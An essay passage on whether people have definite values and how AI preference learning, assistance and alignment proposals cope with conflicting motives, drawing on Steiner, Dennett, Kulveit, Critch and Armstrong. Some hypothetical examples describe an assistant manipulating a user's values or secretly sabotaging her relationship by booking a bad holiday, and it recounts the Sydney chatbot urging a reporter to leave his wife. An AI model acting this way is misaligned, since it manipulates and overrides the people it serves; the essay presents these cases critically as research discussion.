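With the paper's standard values, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant has no pull, 40 steps behind at p = 0.1 and 120 at p = 0.5. If the assistant updates faster, with λ = 0.5, she is only 24 steps behind at p = 0.1.

She may not notice this, because the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate is v/λ however strong the pull is. In the model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer seems to share their values, but hers still seems to, because they have fallen behind together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in norms, people with weakly pulling assistants (p = 0.1) adapted quickly, while those with strongly pulling ones (p = 0.5) remained far from the new norms and kept using their assistants heavily.

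These results follow from assumptions about people and assistants, not from data. Tomašev and colleagues built the pull towards past values into the model, so the model can't show that real assistants have it. The model also scores people by how well they fit the norms around them, so someone who refuses to join in when her society starts persecuting a minority scores badly. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim and accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. In those cases, an assistant that slowed the change might do some good.

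Their suggested remedy, assistants that update faster, also conflicts with protection against manipulation. If Ruth thinks hard about her life and decides that work matters more, an assistant that quickly adopts her new values won't hold her back. But it will adopt values that it talked her into just as quickly. An assistant that updates slowly resists both changes. To treat them differently, an assistant would need a record of how her values changed, and somebody would have to write a rule about which causes of change are acceptable.

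## In what sense people are not agents

A rule about which changes to Ruth's values are acceptable assumes that she has definite values. Some researchers doubt that she does. They accept that it is useful, and often true, to say that Ruth wants a coffee or wants to see her friends. But they deny that the facts about her determine a single set of beliefs and goals that she really has.

This goes further than the finding that many reward functions fit one behaviour. Under that finding, Ruth could still have a true reward function that her behaviour can't reveal but a complete scan of her brain could. If the stronger claim is right, even the scan would not find one, because several descriptions of what she wants would be equally good given all the facts.

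### Why a fitting utility function proves little

Rohin Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the fact that people maximise one doesn't show that they are agents. For example, Mindermann and Armstrong describe an absurd reward function that gives 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else. A similar function would fit a stone rolling downhill, if rolling counts as an action.

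The theorems of decision theory don't make this any more informative. Roughly, they show that people who don't maximise expected utility can end up losing money for nothing, like the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic could lead through a cycle of trades. But whether a student has lost anything depends on what counts as an outcome. She is $3.60 worse off if only money counts, but if an outcome is a whole sequence of events, she may rank "buy, swap and sell back" above the alternatives, in which case her choices are consistent. The theorems can't show that she made a mistake until somebody decides that only money counts.

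McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove more generally that every system can be interpreted as trying to bring about some event in an environment that it believes it is in. If a system always responds in the same way to the same inputs, it even has an interpretation under which its behaviour is the only ideal one, because it believes that any other behaviour would have no chance of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an interpretation would rarely, if ever, be a useful way to explain a real agent.

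Random behaviour is harder to explain by a goal. Suppose Ruth tossed a coin every evening to decide whether to open the form. If some goal made this ideal, always opening the form or never opening it would serve that goal just as well, so the goal would not explain why she tossed the coin. McGregor and colleagues note an exception for systems with limited memory, which can sometimes do best by choosing at random.

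An even emptier interpretation gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything is rational by this standard. The interpretation avoids false predictions only by making none.

A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that the mere existence of a utility function proves little, but argues that it matters whether the function is useful. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Writing down the function it maximises requires already knowing every twitch, so the function can't help predict the next one. A useful function is shorter than the behaviour it explains and also applies to new situations. People are agents in this sense to some degree, but how far such an explanation of their behaviour applies to new situations is still disputed.

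### The thermostat argument

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that describing a system in terms of wants works only within a range of environments, and that this range is too narrow for preference learning. His example is a thermostat with one temperature sensor, one dial and one switch for the furnace. In an ordinary house, we can describe the thermostat as wanting the whole house to be at 20°C, because this predicts when the furnace will come on. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about the cold bedrooms. It now behaves as though it wanted only the ground floor to be at 20°C.

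An observer who describes a thermostat as wanting something can revise the description to cover blocked vents and every other change to the house, but each revision makes it more mechanical. Eventually she has to say that the thermostat wants to raise its output signal whenever its input voltage is below the level set by the dial, and the word "wants" then adds nothing to a circuit diagram.

Steiner thinks the same is true of people. In his ancestors' environment, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If he can get crisps, he eats those instead, so an observer has to say he wants things that taste good. If someone injects him with heroin, he will act as though he wants more, and to predict that the observer needs anatomy and chemistry rather than an account of his tastes.

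Steiner argues that the description in terms of fruit failed because the environment had moved outside the range where that description worked. He doesn't think the crisps revealed that the person had valued taste all along, just as blocking the vents did not reveal that the thermostat's goal had only ever concerned the ground floor. A description that covers more environments isn't for that reason closer to what someone really wants. If it were, the chemical description would be the truest account of the person's values. Steiner concludes that no level of description is privileged.

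The instruction "assume people are agents and infer their values" therefore has no single answer. A learner could conclude that people value nutrition, taste or whatever heroin acts on, and it would stock the kitchen differently in each case. Designers would have to tell it which kind of description to use, or have it learn from people how they describe one another.

The comparison is unfair to people in one respect, because they find other ways to get what they want when one way fails, whereas the thermostat never unblocks a vent. Suppose Ruth wants to get to her sister's wedding and the trains stop running. She will take a coach, borrow a car or ring a friend, and no list of mechanical responses would predict all this as briefly as her goal does. For people, widening the range of environments often makes a description in terms of wants more useful, at least up to a point. But Steiner's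 argument requires only that the description fail somewhere, and a powerful AI system could create many environments that nobody has lived in before.

*Is AI Alignment Possible?* reaches a similar conclusion from the brain's limited capacity. A person cannot store a ranking of every situation she might face, so her present preferences do not settle most of her future choices. Even someone who knew the state of her brain today could not predict with much confidence what she would order for dinner in twenty years, from dishes whose ingredients don't exist yet. Her choice would depend partly on what happened to her in those twenty years, even if a brain can determine answers without storing them, as a short program can print a very long list.

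### Wanting something from the machine

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, objects that anyone who builds an AI system already wants something from it. If people wanted nothing, nobody would have a reason to build the system or to leave it unbuilt, and it would not make sense to warn that a system based on a false theory of people would turn out badly. Taylor also doubts that a model of people without wants could explain why anyone came up with it. For example, someone who thought of people as complicated thermostats would not predict that a person would write an essay making that comparison.

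Steiner replies that the builder does want things, in the ordinary sense that describing her as wanting them helps predict what she will do. The builder can act on her present view of herself, even though it is vague and sometimes wrong. Neither point requires a unique rule for deriving her wants from the physical state of her brain. It doesn't help to say that whatever she finally programs into the machine must be what she really wanted, because that gives her no guidance while she is still deciding.

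In the essay, Steiner suggests that a hypothetical psychological model could divide the function of wanting among several parts, which conflict or support each other depending on the situation. Such a model might predict everything people say about their wants even though no single part represented those wants. Taylor largely agrees that reading a person's wants directly from their physical state would require much more work in psychology and philosophy, but she adds that some models of a person are still better than others.

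Another objection is that people, unlike thermostats, ask themselves what they want. Someone who craves heroin can refuse to count the craving among her values, whereas a thermostat can't reject any description of itself. Steiner mostly agrees, but he thinks introspection is better at producing talk than at ranking states of the world. No separate organ does the introspecting, so dividing a mind into a part that reflects and parts it reflects on is also a choice about how to describe the mind.

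Reflection rules out some descriptions. Steiner accepts that a description in terms of chemistry will not be a good one if the aim is to extend the everyday idea of "our values". But reflection may still leave several candidates. People's considered answers can depend on how someone asks the question, and many participants in the choice blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made.

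### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what it means to treat something as an agent. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a system predicts its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. To take the intentional stance is to treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

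*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses examples of when each stance is useful. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics does. A network that plays the board game Go is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" describes it very simply. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that the intentional stance suits at all, since its descriptions under the two stances are about equally short.

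*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the intentional stance as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. But Dennett did not think beliefs and desires were mere fictions. In *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that many different movements would have placed the same order for shares.

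Taylor's defence of agency resembles Dennett's. She points out that someone who knows that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wants to win can predict that he will beat a random opponent, even without being able to predict his moves. Such predictions are good evidence that people's behaviour contains a real pattern, but they don't show that only one set of goals fits it. Dennett himself allowed that two interpretations of a person might work equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He could treat this as a rare curiosity because rival interpretations usually agree about what the person will do next. Their disagreements matter much more for a system that acts on the person's behalf in new situations.

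### Formal tests of agency

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a system that an observer describes by listing how it responds to its inputs. An observer describes an agent by naming a goal and assuming that the system pursues it, apart from occasional errors. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability and then applies Bayes' rule:

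P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability of the behaviour over all the agents that the observer considers, and D is the average over all the devices.

The experiment uses a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons, or as a device that reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability under each description, so a lower score means a better fit. A description that scores 7 points lower than another makes the behaviour about a thousand times more probable.

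| What the triangle does | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon it could reach in 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92 per cent probability |

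The triangle that changes direction counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed for rare changes of goal. When they assumed one goal throughout, its misfit as an agent rose to 92.1, and the device description fit better. Each change of goal makes the agent description less probable, so this allowance would not help much with a triangle that changed goals at every step.

The test would probably give different results for different parts of a person's life. Ruth's journey to the wedding would look like an agent's behaviour. Her evenings with the application form might look more like the behaviour of a device that responds to the clock, her manager and her tiredness. The result would also depend on which goals the observer considered. If Ruth opens the form because she likes to feel that she could leave, and the observer hasn't listed that as a goal, her behaviour will look like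 a routine. Even when the test favours the agent description, it does not show that the same goal explains the rest of what she does.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this test depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, so the test might wrongly classify it as an agent. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

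In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it tries to go left, the probability is only 0.3. Researchers can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left and let the mouse learn about the change. If the mouse starts going left, it had been going right because of the cheese.

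A thermostat is not an agent in this sense, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. People easily count as agents, since they usually adapt when someone tells them that their actions will have different consequences. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless remark that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

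The test identifies which outcomes a particular decision depends on, and a person can pass it without having one set of goals. Jørgensen and colleagues also use a weak definition of a non-trivial agent, under which a system only has to respond rationally according to some utility function and behave differently in at least two settings. They also mention the idea that a mind consists of smaller agents, in which case no single level would be the right one at which to look for agency.

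*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes to check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting on them in the way that best achieves some goal. But McGregor and colleagues observe that there is rarely only one reasonable way to treat a system as if it were an agent.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every judgement about agency depends on prior commitments, such as where an observer draws the boundary between a system and its environment. It quotes Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that the result of their own test for agency depends on the choice of variables. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system, and proposes examining how the system processes information. This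 objection may be too strict, because a fact can depend on a frame and still be objective. For example, a train's speed relative to the track is an objective fact. Facts about agency could be objective in the same way, but a preference learner would still need somebody to choose the frame.

### Habits that outlast their rewards

Psychologists have long used an experiment much like the one with the mouse, in which they make a reward worthless and check whether the action that earned it stops. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then used a drug that made the rats ill to give them an aversion to the pellets. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced nothing, so the rats could not learn anything new from it. They still pressed it less than rats without the aversion, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the pellets.

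Adams reported in 1982 that the amount of practice rats had affected whether they kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, while those that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call an action a habit when it continues even though its reward is no longer wanted.

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported a similar effect in people in 2009. Participants pressed buttons to earn two kinds of snack, and then ate one kind until they were sick of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not.

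Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training, two of which closely followed the 2009 study. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues reported that the amount of training had no overall effect in a preregistered experiment across four laboratories. An exploratory analysis suggested that it had the expected effect on less stressed participants, but this finding needs a separate test.

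The evidence for habits is better when people have no time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had participants practise for days which key to press for each symbol, then changed some of the pairings. People who had to answer within a fraction of a second often pressed the old key, but with slightly more time they pressed the new one. Outside the laboratory, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked it. They ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, or when they had to use their non-dominant hand.

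These studies suggest that a few days of training seldom turn people into devices, and that a moment's thought or an unfamiliar setting is often enough to restore control by a goal. But a few days in a laboratory may be a poor model of habits built up over years. A similar test would work for Ruth. If she still opened the advertisement at ten every evening after learning that the employer in Bristol had filled the post, her past visits would be weak evidence that she wanted to move.

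### Conflict between successive motives

Even when people pursue a goal, they may stop wanting it before they reach it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that a person is more like a population of interests that take turns in control and bargain with one another than like a single chooser. On his account, the interest in control in the morning can try to limit what another will do at night.

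Ainslie found a simple form of this in pigeons. In an experiment published in 1974, they could peck a key for a small amount of food at once, or leave it alone and get more food later. Most pecked it on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then added a second key, which lit up earlier. Pecking it removed the option of the smaller reward, so the pigeon had to wait for the larger one. Only three of the ten pigeons pecked this key consistently, so the result shows only that some pigeons can learn to do this.

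People can also restrain themselves without a key, and Ainslie explains this with the hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues built into their model. Suppose that a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Every third night, someone chooses between wine, worth 6 that evening, and a clear head, worth 10 the next day. If she considers tonight alone, wine is worth 6 and a clear head is worth 10/2 = 5, so she drinks. If she expects tonight's choice to set a precedent for the next three occasions, she compares the totals:

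wine: 6 + 1.5 + 0.86 + 0.6 ≈ 8.96

clear head: 5 + 2 + 1.25 + 0.91 ≈ 9.16

She now stays sober, although she values the wine and the clear head as much as before. Her choice depends on whether she sees tonight as an exception and whether she believes her later selves will keep to the rule.

The same behaviour can also be described as that of a single agent. Evans and colleagues would give her one set of utilities and a flawed planner, so that choosing the wine is a planning failure. In Ainslie's description there is no single planner, and the interest that wants the wine is as much hers as the one that regrets it. Experiments on discounting show that motives conflict over time, but not which description is correct.

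### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar dispute about how to judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent. A common approach is to work out what someone would choose without her biases and treat that as her true preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) argue that this approach assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a faulty psychological shell that distorts what the agent tries to do. They argue that there is no good psychological evidence for this assumption.

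"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) considers a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. It then imagines a SuperReasoner, who has the customer's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. The SuperReasoner's choice may still depend on the display, because seeing cake may simply make him feel like eating it. That feeling is not an error of reasoning, so better reasoning need not remove its effect. An economist who corrects all of the customer's errors may therefore still not find a consistent preference.

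Douglas Bernheim defends a standard of welfare that doesn't need an inner agent. With Antonio Rangel, he proposed in 2009 that an option is better for a person than an alternative if she never chooses the alternative when both are available. By this rule, neither cake nor fruit is better for the cafeteria customer, because his choice depends on the display. But if he never takes stale cake when he could have fresh, fresh cake is better for him. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim accepts that people may form their judgements only when they have to choose. He would disregard a choice if the person misunderstood what the options were, for instance if the customer thought the fruit was wax.

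Bernheim's standard avoids inventing preferences, but it often leaves options unranked. It would rank Ruth's two Bristol offers, which differ only in salary, but neither of them against Leeds. Economists can rank more options by setting more of her choices aside, but then they need independent evidence that she misunderstood her options. If they set choices aside merely because those choices conflict with the rest, they are assuming an inner rational agent again. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that economists should ask whether people have more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, instead of ranking outcomes by people's welfare.

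### Mistakes need a goal

If Ruth thinks that a flat in Bristol costs £300 a month more than it does, her belief is false whatever she wants. But it makes her choice worse only if it gets in the way of a goal she has, such as saving for a house. To call anyone's choice a predictive mistake, an observer therefore has to assume that the person had a goal and be able to say what they would have counted as success.

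The goal only has to explain part of what she does. Her wish to save money may explain her choices about rent, bills and holidays well enough for an assistant to correct the figure and see her change her mind. Similarly, the cinema-goers disliked stale popcorn, so their habit failed to serve a goal they had. Bernheim's standard also works with such limited goals, since it depends only on what a person would choose if she understood her options.

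If no goal fits a person's behaviour better than its rivals, it is unclear whether she is making a mistake at all. Someone who eats crisps every evening is making a mistake if she wants to be well nourished, but not if she wants food that tastes good. Each of these goals might predict her behaviour well in some kitchens and badly in others. Telling her how much salt the crisps contain would correct any false belief about them. But if she then ate them on some evenings and threw them away on others, an observer who knew everything about crisps and her brain might still have no grounds for saying which evenings were the mistakes.

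## Acting for a person who is not a single agent

An assistant acting for Ruth needs some idea of what "do what Ruth wants" means, even if no single goal explains how she spends her evenings. Suppose she consists of several motives, a picture of the world, and a process that turns these into action. "What Ruth wants" could then mean the actions this process produces, the aim of each motive, or the actions a better process would produce from the same motives.

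### A mind made of predictions

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, sketches such a mind in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). He starts from predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its models when the predictions fail. A related theory, active inference, adds that the same machinery produces action, so the brain can also remove a prediction error by changing the world to match the prediction. For example, someone whose brain "predicts" a full stomach can remove the error by eating.

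On this account, a motive is a mechanism that tracks one variable, predicts that it will be at a desirable level, and signals an error when it isn't. The variable may be as simple as hunger or as complicated as social status. Many of these mechanisms run at once on limited computing power, and like Ainslie's interests they compete or bargain for control. Kulveit compares the result to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Each player may have clear goals, but anyone who treated the sequence of joint outcomes as one agent's choices would generally find no sensible preferences behind it.

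In this model, motives affect action only through the brain's predictions, which also contain the person's beliefs. Someone who strongly predicts that she will fail may therefore act in ways that make her fail, because failure matches the prediction. An observer could call this a false belief about her abilities or a wish to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't choose between descriptions of this kind from behaviour alone. If Kulveit is right, examining her brain might not be enough either, because one structure serves as both belief and motive. He also suspects that her values may not extend in any definite way to situations that her models of the world don't cover.

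Kulveit calls this a best guess. In the discussion under the essay, he gave a probability of 0.95 to predictive processing as an account of perception, 0.6 to active inference as a basic design of the brain, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that links them to competing sub-agents. He seems to trust this hypothesis more than active inference, even though he built the model on active inference. These probabilities are consistent only if the sub-agents don't depend on active inference.

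A commenter on the essay agreed with its conclusions but thought that active inference did little to support them. Some versions of active inference reproduce ordinary utility maximisation exactly. People also seek novelty more than a mind built to avoid surprise should. Separating beliefs from values is difficult even without active inference, because one standard version of expected utility theory allows the same preferences to be divided between the two in more than one way.

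The parts do not always conflict. People behave more like single agents in narrow matters, such as exchanging stocks for money, where one mechanism can stay in control. But when they trade money against free time or friendship, many accept very different rates on different occasions. Kulveit also expects the parts to agree easily on some things, such as not dying horribly.

### Three ways to serve several motives

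Suppose that Ruth could also apply for a senior post in Leeds. The table scores how well each option serves three of her motives.

| Option | Career | Friends | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in Bristol | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry on as now | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Senior post in Leeds | 7 | 7 | 4 |

If her mind settles the matter by something like a majority vote, she carries on as now, because two of the three motives favour that over either alternative. Adding the scores gives 11 for Bristol, 16 for carrying on and 18 for the senior post, so a process that weighed how strongly each motive favoured each option would choose the senior post. The sum assumes that a point means the same for each motive.

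In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Kulveit and a co-author argue that alignment proposals handle such conflicts in very different ways, usually implicitly. The title refers to the idea that people may not be aligned with themselves. If being aligned with Ruth requires reliably advancing all her motives, then Ruth is not aligned with herself, because she doesn't reliably advance them all.

A system can serve the output of the whole process, which here means helping Ruth carry on. Simple forms of IRL do this because they treat behaviour as the choices of a single agent. Approval-directed systems and RLHF do it when they rely on a person's final rating. An assistance game also learns from the output, but the machine can influence which motives produce it. If the machine asks Ruth about her career on Monday morning and about her friends after dinner on Saturday, different parts of her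 mind may produce the answers.

This option neglects whatever loses the internal contest. A person who is torn may also give neither approval nor disapproval, which looks like indifference to a learner. A capable system also has a reason to change the contest. Kulveit and his co-author imagine a user who asks an assistant to make her more productive at work. The assistant notices that she would work more if she stopped caring about her friends, family, sport and art. It may understand that she doesn't really want to stop caring about them, but it does what she asked.

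A system can instead learn what each of a person's motives is directed at and replace the person's way of combining those motives with a better one. In Ruth's case it would recommend the senior post. In the essay's example of how this fails, a user asks for a nice holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her internal dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, so it books a horrible place to start a quarrel that will end the relationship.

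The assistant might be right about the fear, and a friend who noticed it might reasonably mention it. But the user's way of weighing her fears against her affections is also part of her, and the assistant overrules it without asking. Serving the output has the opposite fault because it protects her way of deciding even if tiredness or habit always determines the result. Under either rule, the assistant can't distinguish a bad process from one that is simply hers.

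The remaining option is to train a model on enough data about a person that it represents everything, including her motives, her beliefs and how she combines them. Large language models do something similar with human writing, so a chat assistant trained with RLHF partly fits this option too. The ratings it is trained on record people's outputs, but the underlying network may have learned a good deal about what produces those outputs.

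It is unclear what such a system should do next. The usual plan is to give the modelled mind more time and computing power, but its parts may not gain equally. Ruth can compare two salaries in a second, but imagining ten years of ordinary evenings with friends takes long thought. More thought might therefore strengthen her desire for friendship, or it might produce better arguments for putting her career first. Even if every part improved at the same rate, the balance between them could shift. Kulveit and his co-author conclude that the result may depend more on these dynamics than on what the person originally wanted.

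The essay uses a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, to show how much can be excused when the choice of standard is left unstated. The chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, which the conversation gave him. The essay argues that the chatbot did pretty well if judged by his desire for a story. A standard that counts this conversation as a success is too loose to use for training.

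### Weights that follow the better forecaster

A system that serves the parts directly needs a rule for combining their goals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives one for a machine that serves two parties with different goals and beliefs. Critch has couples and nations in mind, but the mathematics applies to any two parties.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would give one party more, by that party's own expectations, without giving the other less. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when the parties share their beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Critch proves that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ. The machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and it has to update the weights:

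new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to what the machine has observed

Critch explains this with a cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot that shares it out, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If the robot gives all of it to Alice when it looks red and all of it to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan to an even split. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out, because it has no reason to take the colour into account. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to the same person whatever the colour. Under Critch's rule, if the weights start equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 90 per cent and Bob's 10 per cent, so Alice gets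 the whole cake.

The rule therefore settles a bet. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) stress that the rule assumes each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Without that assumption, Alice might take Bob's confidence as evidence and no longer want the bet.

Now suppose that Ruth's career motive and her attachment to her friends come with different forecasts and start with equal weight. The career motive gives a probability of 0.9 to a friend cancelling dinner, and the attachment gives 0.5. Three dinners in a row fall through. The weights are then in the ratio

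0.5 × 0.9³ : 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.3645 : 0.0625

which is about 85 per cent to 15 per cent. From then on, a choice has to matter nearly six times as much to the attachment as to the career motive before the attachment prevails. After ten cancellations, the career motive would have more than 99 per cent of the weight.

This can be fair between two people. Each accepted the bet because she thought she would win, and a machine that refused to settle it would leave both with less than they expected. But Ruth's motives aren't people who agreed to a bet, and she has to live with the loss as well as the win. The cancellations are a good reason to expect fewer dinners, but they don't show that dinners with friends are worth less to her when they happen. Critch suggests that a mind that updated this way might feel as if it were finding the answer to a moral question. Ruth might mistake learning that her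 friends were busy for learning that friendship matters less than she thought.

Kulveit and his co-author call the theorem a partial solution but find it "somewhat cruel", because a part could lose its values just by predicting badly. They add that parts with limited computing power have to divide it between working out what they value and modelling the world. A part with simple values can use more of it for prediction, so simple values would tend to end up with more weight. The rule could also reward pessimism. If a person's expectation of failure helps cause her to fail, the pessimistic part of her looks like an excellent forecaster and gains weight each time.

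The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other completely is also Pareto optimal. Two nations can refuse such a deal and build separate machines, but a motive can't be separated from the person who has it. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and if the motives share one model of the world, as the self-unalignment essay assumes in its toy model, those weights never change, because the same predictions apply to every motive.

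### Building a utility function from fragments

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Armstrong's research agenda tries to supply what behaviour leaves undetermined, and sets out how to synthesise one person's preferences into a utility function. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a kind of IRL in which people build in the assumptions, definitions, learning method and process of synthesis, and the AI system does most of the inference.

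Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which are judgements a person makes mentally between imagined situations that differ in only a few ways. Ruth might picture a Sunday alone in Bristol and a Sunday with friends in Leeds, and find the second better. Each judgement covers a tiny part of the world, and many contradict each other. The system extends them to complete futures, puts them on a common scale, weights them and adds them up. Ruth also has preferences about her preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. If she wishes she cared less about status, the system can reduce the weight of her judgements about it.

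Each step requires a decision that the facts about Ruth's mind may not settle. Designers have to say whether a daydream or a craving counts as a preference, and how far a judgement about one Sunday extends to a whole life. Their choice of common scale can also change the result. Suppose that Bristol scores 6 for career and 3 for friends, while Leeds scores 2 and 6. Adding these scores puts Bristol ahead, 9 to 8. One simple method rescales career and friends separately, so that the best option on each scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If these are the only two cities on the list, they then tie at 1 each.

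| Extra option on the list, which nobody has offered her | Bristol | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A dream job (career 10, friends 3) | 0.5 | 1 |
| A remote posting (career 2, friends 0) | 1.5 | 1 |

The dream job makes the career difference between the two cities look small, and the remote posting does the same for the difference in friendship. Whoever chooses the futures on the list can therefore decide where Ruth should live without changing any of her judgements about the two cities.

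*Full toy model for preference learning* tries the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences, and aims to capture them all, along with the agent's meta-preferences, in one utility function. Armstrong reports that the exercise made him suspect there is a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one he had proposed. This is useful progress, but it also shows that designers invent and revise the procedure.

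He aims for an adequate utility function, not the only correct one. On this view, some arbitrary choices do little harm because people's partial preferences rule out the worst results. For instance, a system might find that human company sometimes causes pain and conclude that people would be better off without it. Hardly anyone has partial preferences that favor total loneliness, so a synthesis based on them would exclude that plan. This is a good reply where a person's partial preferences mostly agree, but it helps less with Ruth, because her two lives are both acceptable and her partial preferences are split between them.

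Meta-preferences don't always settle such a division. Kulveit and his co-author argue that the conflict can recur among the meta-preferences, leaving a person with several stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences and no reason to favour one. Ruth could approve of her ambition when she is ambitious and of her contentment when she is content.

A similar problem arises when combining different people's preferences. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's utility function by intensity and adding them. One argument against this is that many people have preferences about what others do or experience, such as wanting them to share a religion. If these count in full, a person loses influence over her own life when enough others feel strongly about how she lives. Ruth's wish to stop missing her friends is likewise a preference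 about another of her motives, and the system has to decide whether to count it.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, instead of trying to satisfy a person's preferences as a whole. Ruth does something like this at work when she checks a prescription for dangerous combinations and explains the dose. She doesn't need to know which of the customer's motives is the real one to do this.

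For a general assistant, they start from the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone values. When a person faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to help her harm others. With Ruth, it would find out how newcomers to Bristol get on, correct her figure for the rent and mention the senior post in Leeds, but it would not submit the form for her. None of this requires a single ranking of her options.

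Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it would make their own lives better, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard. This makes some disagreements between raters easier to handle, since two people with different tastes can agree that an answer is false. Raters can still make prediction errors, however, and these affect their ratings.

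They accept reward functions for some tasks. When buying groceries or planning a journey, people can usually say how much more they would pay for better quality or how much extra time they would spend for more comfort, and a single score does little damage if the system's reach is limited. Problems start when designers apply such a score to a person's whole life.

### Recording reasons as well as rankings

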